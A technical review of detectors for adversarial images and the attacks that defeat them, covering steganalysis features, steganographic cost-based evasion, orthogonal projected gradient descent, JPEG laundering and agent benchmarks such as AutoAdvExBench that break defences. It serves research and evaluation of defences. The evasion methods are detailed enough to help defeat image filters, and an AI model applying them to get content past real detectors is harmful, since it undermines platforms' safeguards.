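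A steganographer picks the pixels to change so that the result still looks statistically normal, while an ordinary adversarial attack changes pixels only to fool the classifier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) expected this difference to help the defender. A bigger perturbation budget makes an attack harder for a classifier to resist, but it also moves the image further from what steganalysts expect of a natural image.

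### From pixels to counts

Steganalysis detectors of this period mostly worked as follows:

1. Predict each pixel from its neighbours.
2. Subtract the prediction from the true value. The remainder, or residual, contains little of the picture's content and most of its fine noise.
3. Divide each residual by a step size, round it to a whole number, and replace anything beyond a limit T with the limit itself.
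4. Count how often each combination of rounded residuals occurs side by side.
5. Train a classifier on the counts from natural and altered images.

For example, an attack might change a row of eight pixels in a smooth part of a photograph by moving each value up or down by 2. The prediction for each of the six inner pixels is the average of its left and right neighbours, the step size is 2, and T is 1.

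| | Natural row | Perturbed row |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 107, 109, 110 | 102, 99, 101, 106, 104, 109, 111, 108 |
| Residuals | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −2.5, −1.5, 3.5, −3.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Rounded and limited | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1 |

The pair (0, 0) appears five times in the natural row and never in the perturbed row, which has (−1, 1) twice and (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) once each. A whole image contains tens of thousands of such pairs, and the classifier learns which frequencies are normal. In grass or hair, natural residuals already vary a lot, so the same perturbation would change the counts much less.

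Liu and colleagues used two standard sets of counts. In the smaller one, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), the residual is the difference between a pixel and the next one. SPAM keeps differences from −3 to 3 and records how likely each value is to follow each pair of values. That gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 numbers for the horizontal and vertical directions together and another 343 for the diagonals, for a total of 686. The larger set, the spatial rich model (SRM), uses 45 different predictors and counts residuals in groups of four, which produces 34,671 numbers per image.

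### A linear filter on handwritten digits

Schöttle and colleagues skipped the counting and used only the residuals. Their filter predicts a pixel by adding half of each neighbour above, below, left and right, then subtracting a quarter of each diagonal neighbour. If all eight neighbours have the value 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100. The detector's score for an image of n pixels is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ),

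where xᵢ is the true value, x̂ᵢ is the prediction, and the weight wᵢ is larger where the surrounding pixels vary little. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any of 50,000 natural MNIST training digits.

The experiment used projected gradient descent to attack 10,000 test digits at 50 different budgets. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but ignored the detector, which makes this a zero-knowledge test. One classifier was an ordinary network, and the other had undergone adversarial training on images that included adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

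| Budget (L∞) | Detected, ordinary classifier | Detected, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The detector never flagged a natural digit. It did much worse on attacks against the adversarially trained classifier, apparently because those attacks changed more pixels uniformly, and the filter could still predict them. But that classifier resisted most small-budget attacks even without the detector. When Schöttle and colleagues gave it the unflagged images, it classified at least 96% of them correctly at every budget.

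This is a good result, but MNIST is an easy dataset. Carlini and Wagner had shown that its blank margins made Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector look far better than it was. Schöttle's weights are largest in flat areas such as these margins, so his detector may have had the same advantage. The score is also simple arithmetic, so an attacker who knew about the filter could compute the score's gradient and add a penalty to the attack. Schöttle and colleagues thought it would be very hard to defeat both the filter and the adversarially trained classifier with the same image, but they didn't try an adaptive attack.

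### Rich features on photographs

Liu and colleagues worked with larger pictures because small ones contain too few pixels for reliable counts. An MNIST digit, for example, has 784 pixels, far fewer than the number of SRM features. They took 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, made an adversarial version of each against the classifier VGG-16, and set aside 10,000 photographs for testing. Their classifier was an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, each of which computes a weighted sum of its features, with the weights chosen to best separate the two classes.

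They also tried to improve the features by guessing where an attacker would make changes. For gradient attacks, they chose 100 wrong labels at random, computed the gradient of the loss towards each one, scaled the gradient sizes to between 0 and 1, and averaged them:

P = (1/100) Σ norm( |∇J(X, yᵢ)| ).

J(X, yᵢ) is the loss for classifying image X as the wrong label yᵢ. The result P is a map of how likely the attacker is to change each pixel. The enhanced SRM still examines residuals in groups of four, but for each group it adds the highest probability among the four to a count, instead of adding 1. Groups in areas the attacker would probably leave alone then have little effect. The map for a natural image was quite similar to the map for its adversarial version, so the detector can compute the map from whichever image it receives.

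The table shows detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets. The iterative attack is projected gradient descent starting from the original image, and both gradient sign attacks use a budget of 2 out of 255. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest wrong label and stops as soon as the label changes.

| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 94.3% (5.1%) | 97.0% (2.8%) | 97.9% (2.4%) | 98.1% (1.9%) |
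| Iterative gradient sign | 94.1% (6.0%) | 96.4% (2.9%) | 97.0% (3.3%) | 97.2% (2.9%) |
| DeepFool | 84.8% (14.5%) | 86.3% (11.3%) | 94.9% (5.6%) | 95.3% (5.0%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 67.8% (30.4%) | 83.0% (19.8%) | 90.9% (11.9%) | 93.4% (7.7%) |

The enhancement helped most where the plain features were weakest. Even so, the best detector for Carlini and Wagner's attack flagged 7.7% of natural photographs, which would mean 77,000 false alarms per million uploads.

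Liu and colleagues trained and tested every detector on the same attack. For unknown attacks, they suggested running a series of detectors, one for each common attack method. The detectors' false positives would add up, as they did in Li and Li's layered detector. The map also depends on a list of labels, so a designer protecting a matcher would presumably have to replace the wrong labels with randomly chosen embeddings. Nobody in this line of work seems to have tested that substitution.

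### Does a detector need a gradient to be attacked?

Carlini and Wagner had defeated Gong's and Metzen's detectors by following the gradients of the classifier and the detector together. Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that such attacks "cannot be directly performed" on their detector because it is not a neural network. In the 2019 conference version, they wrote only that the attacks "are hard to be directly performed".

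The argument is partly right, but the obstacle is rounding, not the lack of a neural network. In the perturbed row above, raising the fourth pixel from 106 to 106.1 changes its residual from 3.5 to 3.6. The rounded and limited value is still 1, so the counts and the detector's output stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change the pixel. A larger change may move a residual into another category, but the attacker can't tell that from the gradient.

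An attacker can get around this by trial and error. *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier…* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing attack that raises one pixel by 1, recomputes the features and records how the detector's output changes. It repeats this for every pixel to approximate the gradient. A 512 × 512 picture requires 262,144 trials per round, although storing intermediate results reduces the computation per trial.

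Lorch and colleagues developed a faster method. It computes the true SPAM features when checking whether an image passes, but uses a smooth imitation of them when computing the gradient. Suppose m_t measures how closely a group of residuals fits pattern t. The real features assign the group entirely to the best-fitting pattern. The imitation gives pattern t a share of

exp(α m_t) / Σ exp(α mᵢ),

where the sum runs over all patterns. A small change to a pixel now shifts the shares slightly, which produces a usable gradient. If α is large, the imitation is accurate but its gradient almost vanishes. If α is small, the gradient is larger but less faithful to the real features. Lorch and colleagues settled on 0.3.

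They tested both methods on 100 enlarged pictures, against detectors trained to recognise enlargement. The trial-and-error attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of pictures, depending on the detector and on how far inside the "natural" region the image had to land, and the faster attack on 99% to 100%. Just getting past an ordinary two-class detector took a distortion of 0.193 brightness levels (the root mean square over all pixels), the same as changing about 4% of the pixels by one level.

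These attacks only had to fool a detector. Fooling a matcher with the same image as well would probably take more distortion. Lorch and colleagues also found SPAM features harder to evade than features learned by a neural network, but hand-made features don't prevent evasion. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack that later defeated the SPAM version of Liu's detector, but reports no test against the SRM version.

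Other researchers built detectors without the supposed protection against gradient-based attacks. The detector in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (2022) feeds SRM residuals and the colour image into a two-part neural network, where an attacker can look for gradients in the usual way.

### Smaller perturbations

Some attacks evade SRM detectors even though they weren't designed to. In *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained SRM detectors against five attacks on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 99.7% for projected gradient descent and 87.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It fell to 65.6% for DDN, a newer attack that searches for very small changes, and to 53.4% for SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels. The SparseFool result is hardly better than guessing. When they trained the detector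 on one attack and tested it on another, many results were also close to 50%.

Their own detector adds a second network that examines the gradient of the classifier's confidence. A very small perturbation tends to make the classifier favor the wrong label only narrowly, and this shows up in the gradient even when the pixels look normal. The combined detector was 91.5% accurate on DDN and 98.3% accurate on SparseFool.

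Chen and colleagues also tried a perfect-knowledge attack, in which the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's method fell from 77.8% to 7.0%. The attack minimised the plain sum of the distortion, the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, with no constant to balance them. It may have done poorly because these terms were badly scaled, which is why Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector failed.

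### Hiding the perturbation where noise is normal

Steganographers have spent years learning how to avoid steganalysis, and an attacker can use what they learned. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tested both steganalysis as a way to detect adversarial images and steganography as a way to evade that detection.

They first addressed a problem that many attack papers ignore. Attacks usually produce fractional pixel values, such as 106.3, but image files store whole numbers. Rounding can destroy a delicate perturbation, so the saved image is no longer adversarial. In earlier work they had built a rounding procedure that keeps the image adversarial while adding little distortion, and they applied it here to every attack that did not already produce whole numbers.

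They then trained three detectors on about 15,600 pairs of natural and adversarial ImageNet photographs, each 224 × 224 pixels. All the adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign attack on the EfficientNet-b0 classifier. The first detector used hand-designed SRM features computed from brightness alone, and the second used a colour version with 18,157 features. The third was SRNet, a neural network that other researchers had designed for steganalysis. The table gives detection rates on new images at a 5% false positive rate.

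| Attack | SRM | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

SRNet performed well on attacks missing from its training data. The SRM results were much worse than those of Liu and colleagues, which Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce. They suggested that this was because their attacks were finer or because they saved the images with whole-number pixel values. Their detectors also had to recognise attacks missing from their training data, but this doesn't explain the 72.0% on the fast gradient sign attack, which was in that data.

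For the attacker's side, they borrowed steganographic costs. A cost estimates how much a change to a particular pixel would help a steganalyst. One cost model, MiPod, charges ℓ²/σ² for changing a pixel value by ℓ, where σ² is the amount of natural noise around it. Let gᵢ measure how strongly raising pixel value i favours the wrong label. The attacker looks for whole-number changes ℓᵢ that minimise

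Σ ( ℓᵢ²/σᵢ² − λ gᵢ ℓᵢ ),

where λ sets how much weight to give to fooling the classifier. For each pixel value, the best choice is λgᵢσᵢ²/2, rounded. Suppose λgᵢ is 1 for two pixels that are equally useful to the attacker. In a clear sky, where σ² might be 0.4, the formula gives 0.2, which rounds to no change. In foliage, where σ² might be 4, it gives a change of 2.

The procedure starts from an image produced by ordinary projected gradient descent and allows only the d integer changes closest to the change that attack made. It then searches for the smallest λ at which the final image still fools the classifier.

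A second cost model, HILL, estimates the noise with simple filters. A third, GINA, also accounts for how nearby changes relate. It processes the image in twelve parts, four for each colour channel, and cuts the cost of a change to a ninth if it matches the direction of changes already made nearby. If a pixel and all its neighbours rise by 2, the value predicted from the neighbours also rises by 2, so the residual stays the same. Schöttle's filter probably missed the uniform changes for a similar reason.

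| Method of producing whole numbers | Mean L2 distortion | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounding procedure | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL, d = 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPod, d = 4 | 114 | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| GINA, d = 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, d = 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

With GINA at d = 4, the colour rich model flagged 3.8% of adversarial images, compared with 5% of natural ones. The distortion nearly tripled, but was still only about 0.6 brightness levels if spread evenly over the image. Bonnet and colleagues could not see it even in the most heavily altered images that got past SRNet.

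They put the chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet at 5.9% with the earlier rounding procedure and 69.9% with GINA. (The text gives the second figure for d = 2, but the rates in the table produce it only for d = 4. For d = 2 they give about 49%.)

This counters Liu's argument. The attack never used a detector's gradient, so a detector without one was no better protected. Like Liu's detector, the colour rich model combines hand-made features with a simple linear classifier, and it lost more of its detection rate than the neural network did. Bonnet and colleagues didn't test Liu's enhanced features, which might have held up better because they give extra weight to the pixels an attacker is likely to change.

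They also left retraining to future work. None of their detectors had been trained on GINA images, and a detector trained on them might catch many more. Recent work on a related problem suggests that retraining can help a great deal. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained forensic networks to recognise images from which software had removed an invisible watermark. With a separate network for each of six removal methods, they caught at least 99% of the processed images, at a false positive rate of about 1%. They then used projected gradient descent to attack one of the networks, and 99.97% of the images evaded it. But a new network trained on those images separated them perfectly from clean ones. A defender using such a filter in front of a matcher would need examples of the new attack before retraining, and the attacker could then adapt again.

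### Newer forensic detectors

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still uses hand-designed features, reducing each image to 51 numbers: 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, nine describe how the image divides into coarse and fine detail, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a set of natural images. Small classifiers trained on these numbers were at least 97.8% accurate when the training and test images came from the same attack.

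Accuracy varied more on unfamiliar attacks. The lowest was 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. The AUROC in that test was still 99.2%, so the scores separated adversarial images from clean ones almost perfectly and the threshold was in the wrong place. Correcting the threshold is easy, but the defender needs examples of the new attack to do it. The main tests did not include an attacker who knew about the 51 features.

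A detector can also fail completely on a new source of images. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) covers attacks hidden in super-resolution models, which enlarge images and fill in detail. Its detector measures how much fine detail the output contains at each scale. The detector was trained on output from two such models and tested on output from a third. Its accuracy was 96.6% when the third model was EDSR, but 50.0% when it was SRCNN, where it flagged none of the adversarial images.

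### What uploading does to the traces

Schöttle, Liu and Bonnet all tested their detectors on images straight from the attack. But according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), social networks typically convert an uploaded image to a standard format, resize it, enhance it and compress it as a JPEG. JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding fine variation within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and residuals measure that variation. An attacker can also recompress an image on purpose to remove traces, which forensic researchers call laundering. Lorch and colleagues point out that this requires little or no knowledge of the detector.

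Goonatilake and Ateniese measured how JPEG compression affects the detection of traces left by UnMarker, a watermark remover. At a 1% false positive rate, their detector caught 96.6% of processed images after compression at quality 90, 93.3% at quality 85 and 74.5% at quality 75. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 98.3% without compression to 27.8% at quality 85. Cropping, rotation, rescaling and colour changes made no difference. The detector's training data included compressed images, so a detector trained only on untouched files might do worse.

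Compression can do even more damage to other forensic detectors. According to *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), Gram-Net, which recognises AI-generated pictures, caught 93.5% of unattacked ones. Compressing these pictures at quality 75 cut the detection rate to 0.5%, while blurring them instead raised it to 98.7%.

Compression also weakens the perturbation, but the attack doesn't always disappear with the trace. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports tests of adversarial images made to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. Compression at quality 90 made the attacks slightly less effective, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than the attacks, and the images generally still fooled the detectors after compression. An attack on a matcher could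 likewise succeed if compression removed the evidence that a filter relied on but left enough of the perturbation to change the match.

Resizing causes a different problem because it leaves its own traces. Lorch and colleagues' ordinary SPAM detector told enlarged pictures from untouched ones with 100% accuracy before anyone attacked it. A filter trained only on untouched photographs could therefore mistake harmless resizing for tampering. To address this, Goonatilake and Ateniese applied the same edits to both the clean and the processed images in their training data. A platform could also run the filter on each file as it arrives, before its own resizing and compression, but many of those files will be copies that other platforms have already compressed.

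## Four later detectors and the attack that got past them

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner wrote a separate attack for each of the ten detectors they defeated. Four years later Oliver Bryniarski, Nabeel Hingun, Pedro Pachuca, Vincent Wang and Nicholas Carlini chose four newer detectors that had been published at leading security or machine learning conferences and that no one had yet broken. They evaded all four with the same slightly modified version of projected gradient descent, which they describe in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

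### What the four detectors look for

The honeypot detector, by Shawn Shan and colleagues, plants small patterns as traps while the classifier is being trained. Each pattern pushes an image towards a particular label. For CIFAR-10, each label has five sets of randomly chosen 3 × 3 squares. An attacker looking for the easiest way to produce that label tends to find a perturbation that activates the same parts of the network as the planted pattern. The defender records the average activations that each pattern causes and flags any image whose activations have a high cosine similarity to that average.

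Dense Layer Analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, is closer to Metzen's detector. It trains a second classifier to tell natural from adversarial images using the outputs of the original classifier's dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer.

Jinyu Tian and colleagues built the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector around a second copy of the classifier, which receives a transformed version of the image. They expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between two labels, where a slight shift in the boundary changes the predicted label. Natural images should lie further away and keep their labels. The detector therefore measures how much the two networks' predictions differ.

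The fourth is the steganalysis detector of Liu and colleagues, which counts how neighbouring pixel values differ. Liu's code was in Matlab, so Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote it, replacing the ensemble of linear classifiers with a three-layer neural network. They used only the plain SPAM features and left out the larger SRM set, saying it brings only a marginal benefit. But in Liu's own results, SRM features did far better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the experiment tested the weakest version of the detector.

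### Why adding the two goals together can fail

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label t. Let L(x′) be a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards t, and let g(x′) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that a negative value means the image passes. The usual approach was to minimise

L(x′) + λ g(x′)

within the perturbation budget, where λ sets how much the detector counts. (Carlini and Wagner's joint function G avoided λ, but only with a carefully chosen formula.)

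When minimizing this sum, the search can keep working on a goal it has already reached. For example, an image may pass the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still labels it correctly. The search can keep lowering the sum by reducing g, and use up the budget without ever fooling the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

The two goals can also conflict. In an image with only two pixels, for example, the gradient of L at the current point might be a = (1, 3) and the gradient of g might be b = (1, −1). The attacker moves against the gradient, so a step aimed only at the classifier could be −0.1a = (−0.1, −0.3). For small steps, each quantity changes by roughly the dot product of the step and its gradient. L falls by about 1, but g rises by about 0.2 because a and b point partly in opposite directions (a · b = −2).

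With the weighted sum, the step is −0.1(a + λb), which changes L by −0.1(10 − 2λ) and g by −0.1(2λ − 2). Both fall only if λ is between 1 and 5. A smaller λ makes the image easier to detect, and a larger one moves the classifier away from the label the attacker wants. If the detector's gradient were 100 times longer, the workable range would be 0.01 to 0.05. The gradients change as the image changes, so a λ that works at the start of a search may fail by the end.

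### Removing the conflicting part

Bryniarski and colleagues' simpler remedy is to drop the sum and lower either L or g at each step. If the classifier does not give label t, the step lowers L. Otherwise, it lowers g. They call this Selective Projected Gradient Descent in the 2022 conference version. It needs no λ, but successive steps can still undo each other. In the example, a step that lowers L by 1 raises g by 0.2.

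The orthogonal version takes the gradient for the current goal and subtracts the part that lies along the other gradient:

a⊥ = a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b.

In the example, a · b is −2 and b · b is 2, so a⊥ = (1, 3) + (1, −1) = (2, 2). The step −0.1a⊥ = (−0.2, −0.2) lowers L by 0.8 and leaves g where it was. The attacker gives up a fifth of the progress on the classifier and loses no ground on the detector. When the detector's turn comes, the attack swaps the roles of a and b. This gives b⊥ = (1, −1) + 0.2(1, 3) = (1.2, −0.4), and the step lowers g by 0.16 without changing L. (The published formula has the two gradients the other way round inside the projection, which under the usual notation would not produce a vector at right angles to b. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

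The method has two weaknesses. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction would leave nothing, although that is unlikely with thousands of pixel values to adjust. The subtraction also removes the shared part when the two gradients agree, so the attacker loses progress against the detector that would not have set back the other goal.

Both versions should be easier to adapt to an image matcher than G, which needs a list of labels. They require only a gradient for each model and a way to check whether the matcher has been fooled, which here means that the similarity has crossed the threshold τ.

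### What the attack achieved

The attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier and the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the steganalysis detector on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The L∞ limits on the change to any pixel value were 0.01 and 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.5 and 8 brightness levels out of 255.

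The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against both models, with each detector's threshold set for 5% false positives. The second column is the highest success rate from the detector's original evaluation.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.031 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
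| Dense Layer Analysis | 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM) | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

Without an attack, the honeypot classifier was right 87% of the time and the Sensitivity Inconsistency classifier 94%. A one-step attack that ignored the honeypot detector cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector distinguished those images from natural ones with an AUROC of 99.4%. The orthogonal attack at the larger budget cut accuracy to 0% for all four defenses, and none of the detectors flagged any of the images.

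At the smaller budget, Dense Layer Analysis resisted the attacks better. The selective attack failed 17% of the time and the orthogonal attack 63%. Perhaps this classifier's gradient and its detector's gradient often pointed in similar directions, so the orthogonal attack discarded useful progress.

Bryniarski and colleagues also set the thresholds to reject 50% of natural images. No one would run a filter that way, but the test shows how natural the adversarial images look to each detector. If they looked exactly like natural images, about half would pass. At the larger budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded 62% of the time against the steganalysis detector, 92% against the honeypot and 98.4% against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector. The last two therefore rated most adversarial images as more natural than a typical real one. (The paper's text puts the honeypot figure above 99.9%,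 which does not fit its own table.)

The attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet with a single graphics processor. The designers of the honeypot detector and of Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial images worked. Bryniarski and colleagues still advise against applying the method blindly to new detectors, which may need a different attack.

### How designers' own tests go wrong

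The low success rates in the table's second column came from the detectors' own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had already found such figures unreliable. They re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. The designers had tested almost all of these with an adaptive attack, whereas almost no defence was tested this way in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, and twelve of the teams confirmed the results.

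The attackers needed no new techniques. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had broken some earlier defence, or with a loss that did not measure what the attacker needed. Several of the thirteen defences reject suspicious images, and the designers of three of these each made a different mistake in testing.

Kevin Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's logits shift more than they would for a natural image. An attack that pushes hard makes the classifier abnormally confident, while an attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image so close to a boundary that noise alters the label. Either way, the logits shift too much. Roth's team had tried making adversarial images resistant to noise, but this did not stop the search from producing abnormal confidence, and they claimed a detection rate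 of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image xₜ with a different label and searched for an x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z is the list of logits. An image that copies the logits of a natural image has normal confidence and usually a normal resistance to noise. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none after the attack also averaged over the noise.

An attacker who wants a false match already does something very similar by steering the embedding of x′ towards that of a real stored photograph. A detector that looks for abnormal embeddings may therefore find less evidence of impersonation than of evasion.

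Shengyuan Hu and colleagues' detector used two opposing tests. The classifier's answer had to stay steady under noise, but an attack also had to be able to change it within a few steps. Hu's team tried an adaptive attack that summed four losses, three of which had no adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the loss for fooling the classifier outweighed the others. They instead made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then blended it with the original in varying proportions until the blend passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

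Xuwang Yin and colleagues' defence came closest to withstanding attack. It has one detector for each label, trained on adversarial images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. The designers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, although an image needs to satisfy only the detector for the label it receives. The corrected attack was selective, much like Bryniarski's later one. It steered the classifier to one label and then raised only that label's detector score. With 5% false positives, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Although 37% is well above zero, ordinary adversarial training gives higher accuracy without a detector.

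### Detectors published in 2026

Three detectors from 2026 also come with adaptive tests by their designers.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of images together, as Grosse and colleagues did with maximum mean discrepancy. They compare the batch with a set of known natural images on two measures computed from the classifier's internal features: how widely the features spread across the batch, and how much each image's features vary under random noise. To set the threshold, they mix the batch with the reference images, split the mixture at random many times and record how large a difference arises by chance. This limits false alarms to 5% of natural batches, as long as those batches come from the same source as the reference images.

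The attacker knows the test's measures and tries to reduce them while raising the classifier's loss, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The test flagged 81.8% of these adaptive batches when each held ten images, compared with 100% when the attacker ignored the test. With batches of 20 or more, it flagged at least 99.8%. Combining the measures matters, because the spread of the features alone flagged only 18.6% of adaptive batches of ten.

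As with Grosse's test, dilution is a bigger problem for a filter. In a test without an adaptive attacker, Zhou and colleagues mixed ten adversarial images with 40 natural ones, and the method flagged 35% of such batches. A single altered photograph among a platform's ordinary uploads would be far more diluted.

A detector that relies on a classifier's internal features stops working when engineers replace the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the old detector and learn a correction that makes the new classifier's features resemble the old ones. They tested it on three collections of small images with a budget of 8 out of 255. Their attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, with both weights fixed at 1 in every experiment. Across all tests the AUROC was 87.7%, and at a fixed threshold the detector was right 70.8% of the time.

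The results for the individual attacks are odd. The table gives the AUROC for *GraphRectify* and for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

| Attack | Steps | *GraphRectify* | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20 | 87.4% | 81.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Adaptive step size | 100 | 91.2% | 87.7% |

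The 100-step attack was the easiest for both detectors to catch, and *GraphRectify* did worst against the crudest attack, even though a longer search should help the attacker or at least do no harm. The attacks differ in more than length, but perturbation waste is a likely explanation. The classifier's loss can keep rising after the label has changed, so a long search may keep making a wrong answer more confident while making less progress on the detector term. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, so they were strong against the classifier, but they may still have been weak against the detector. The selective or orthogonal method would be a better test.

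The same two researchers attacked their next detector more thoroughly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the detector's score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives to "truck". The verifier trains on images built to fool both the classifier and the current verifier, so it learns from adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also describes training a detector this way, with an attacker adjusting the image and a defender adjusting the detector.

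On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, with about 5% false positives and a budget of 8 out of 255. The figure was 56.9% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and 51.3% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. The verifier is a weak filter, since it missed more than half of these attacks, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors in the same way and between 97% and 100% of attacks got past those.

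Nearly all the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. Without it, the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. The method's other new idea was to make the training images imitate the target label's typical activations, called its "signature". This improved the verifier's accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images but weakened detection, since only 51.1% of attacks got through without signatures.

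The protection also depended on how the attacker used the perturbation budget. Against an attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the verifier missed 95.6% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. That budget is large for the 32 × 32 colour images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 in their original form. At that size the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 would be more restrictive, which may explain the lower miss rate.

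All the figures for these three detectors come from their designers, as did the favorable figures for the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues later defeated.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because people have to design each adaptive attack by hand. Language models working as agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defences against adversarial images, of which 51 were real research code and 24 were tidier versions written as exercises. They counted a defence as broken if an attack cut its accuracy to less than half of its normal level. The most successful agent on research code broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%), and another agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%).

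In the conference version later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues combined several agents and raised these figures to 37% and 87%. The defences included detectors, purifiers and adversarially trained classifiers, so the rates for detectors alone may differ. Some adversarially trained classifiers probably keep more than half of their accuracy against any known attack, which would make a score of 100% impossible.

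Many of the failures came from problems with the code and had little to do with the strength of the defence. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. The most successful agent on research code got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the form it needed, and computed usable gradients for only 22.

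Agents have improved a great deal since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. Even the 2025 agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so trying all 75 would have cost at most about $280. A designer could afford to run such agents against a new detector before publishing it.

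## A proof that robust detection implies robust classification

Attacks like these defeat one detector at a time, and a designer can always propose another. Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason to doubt detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2022. The paper shows how to convert any detector that works against every perturbation up to a given size into a classifier that never rejects an image and labels images correctly under perturbations up to half that size. Robust classifiers are very hard to build, so a detector that would yield an excellent one deserves suspicion.

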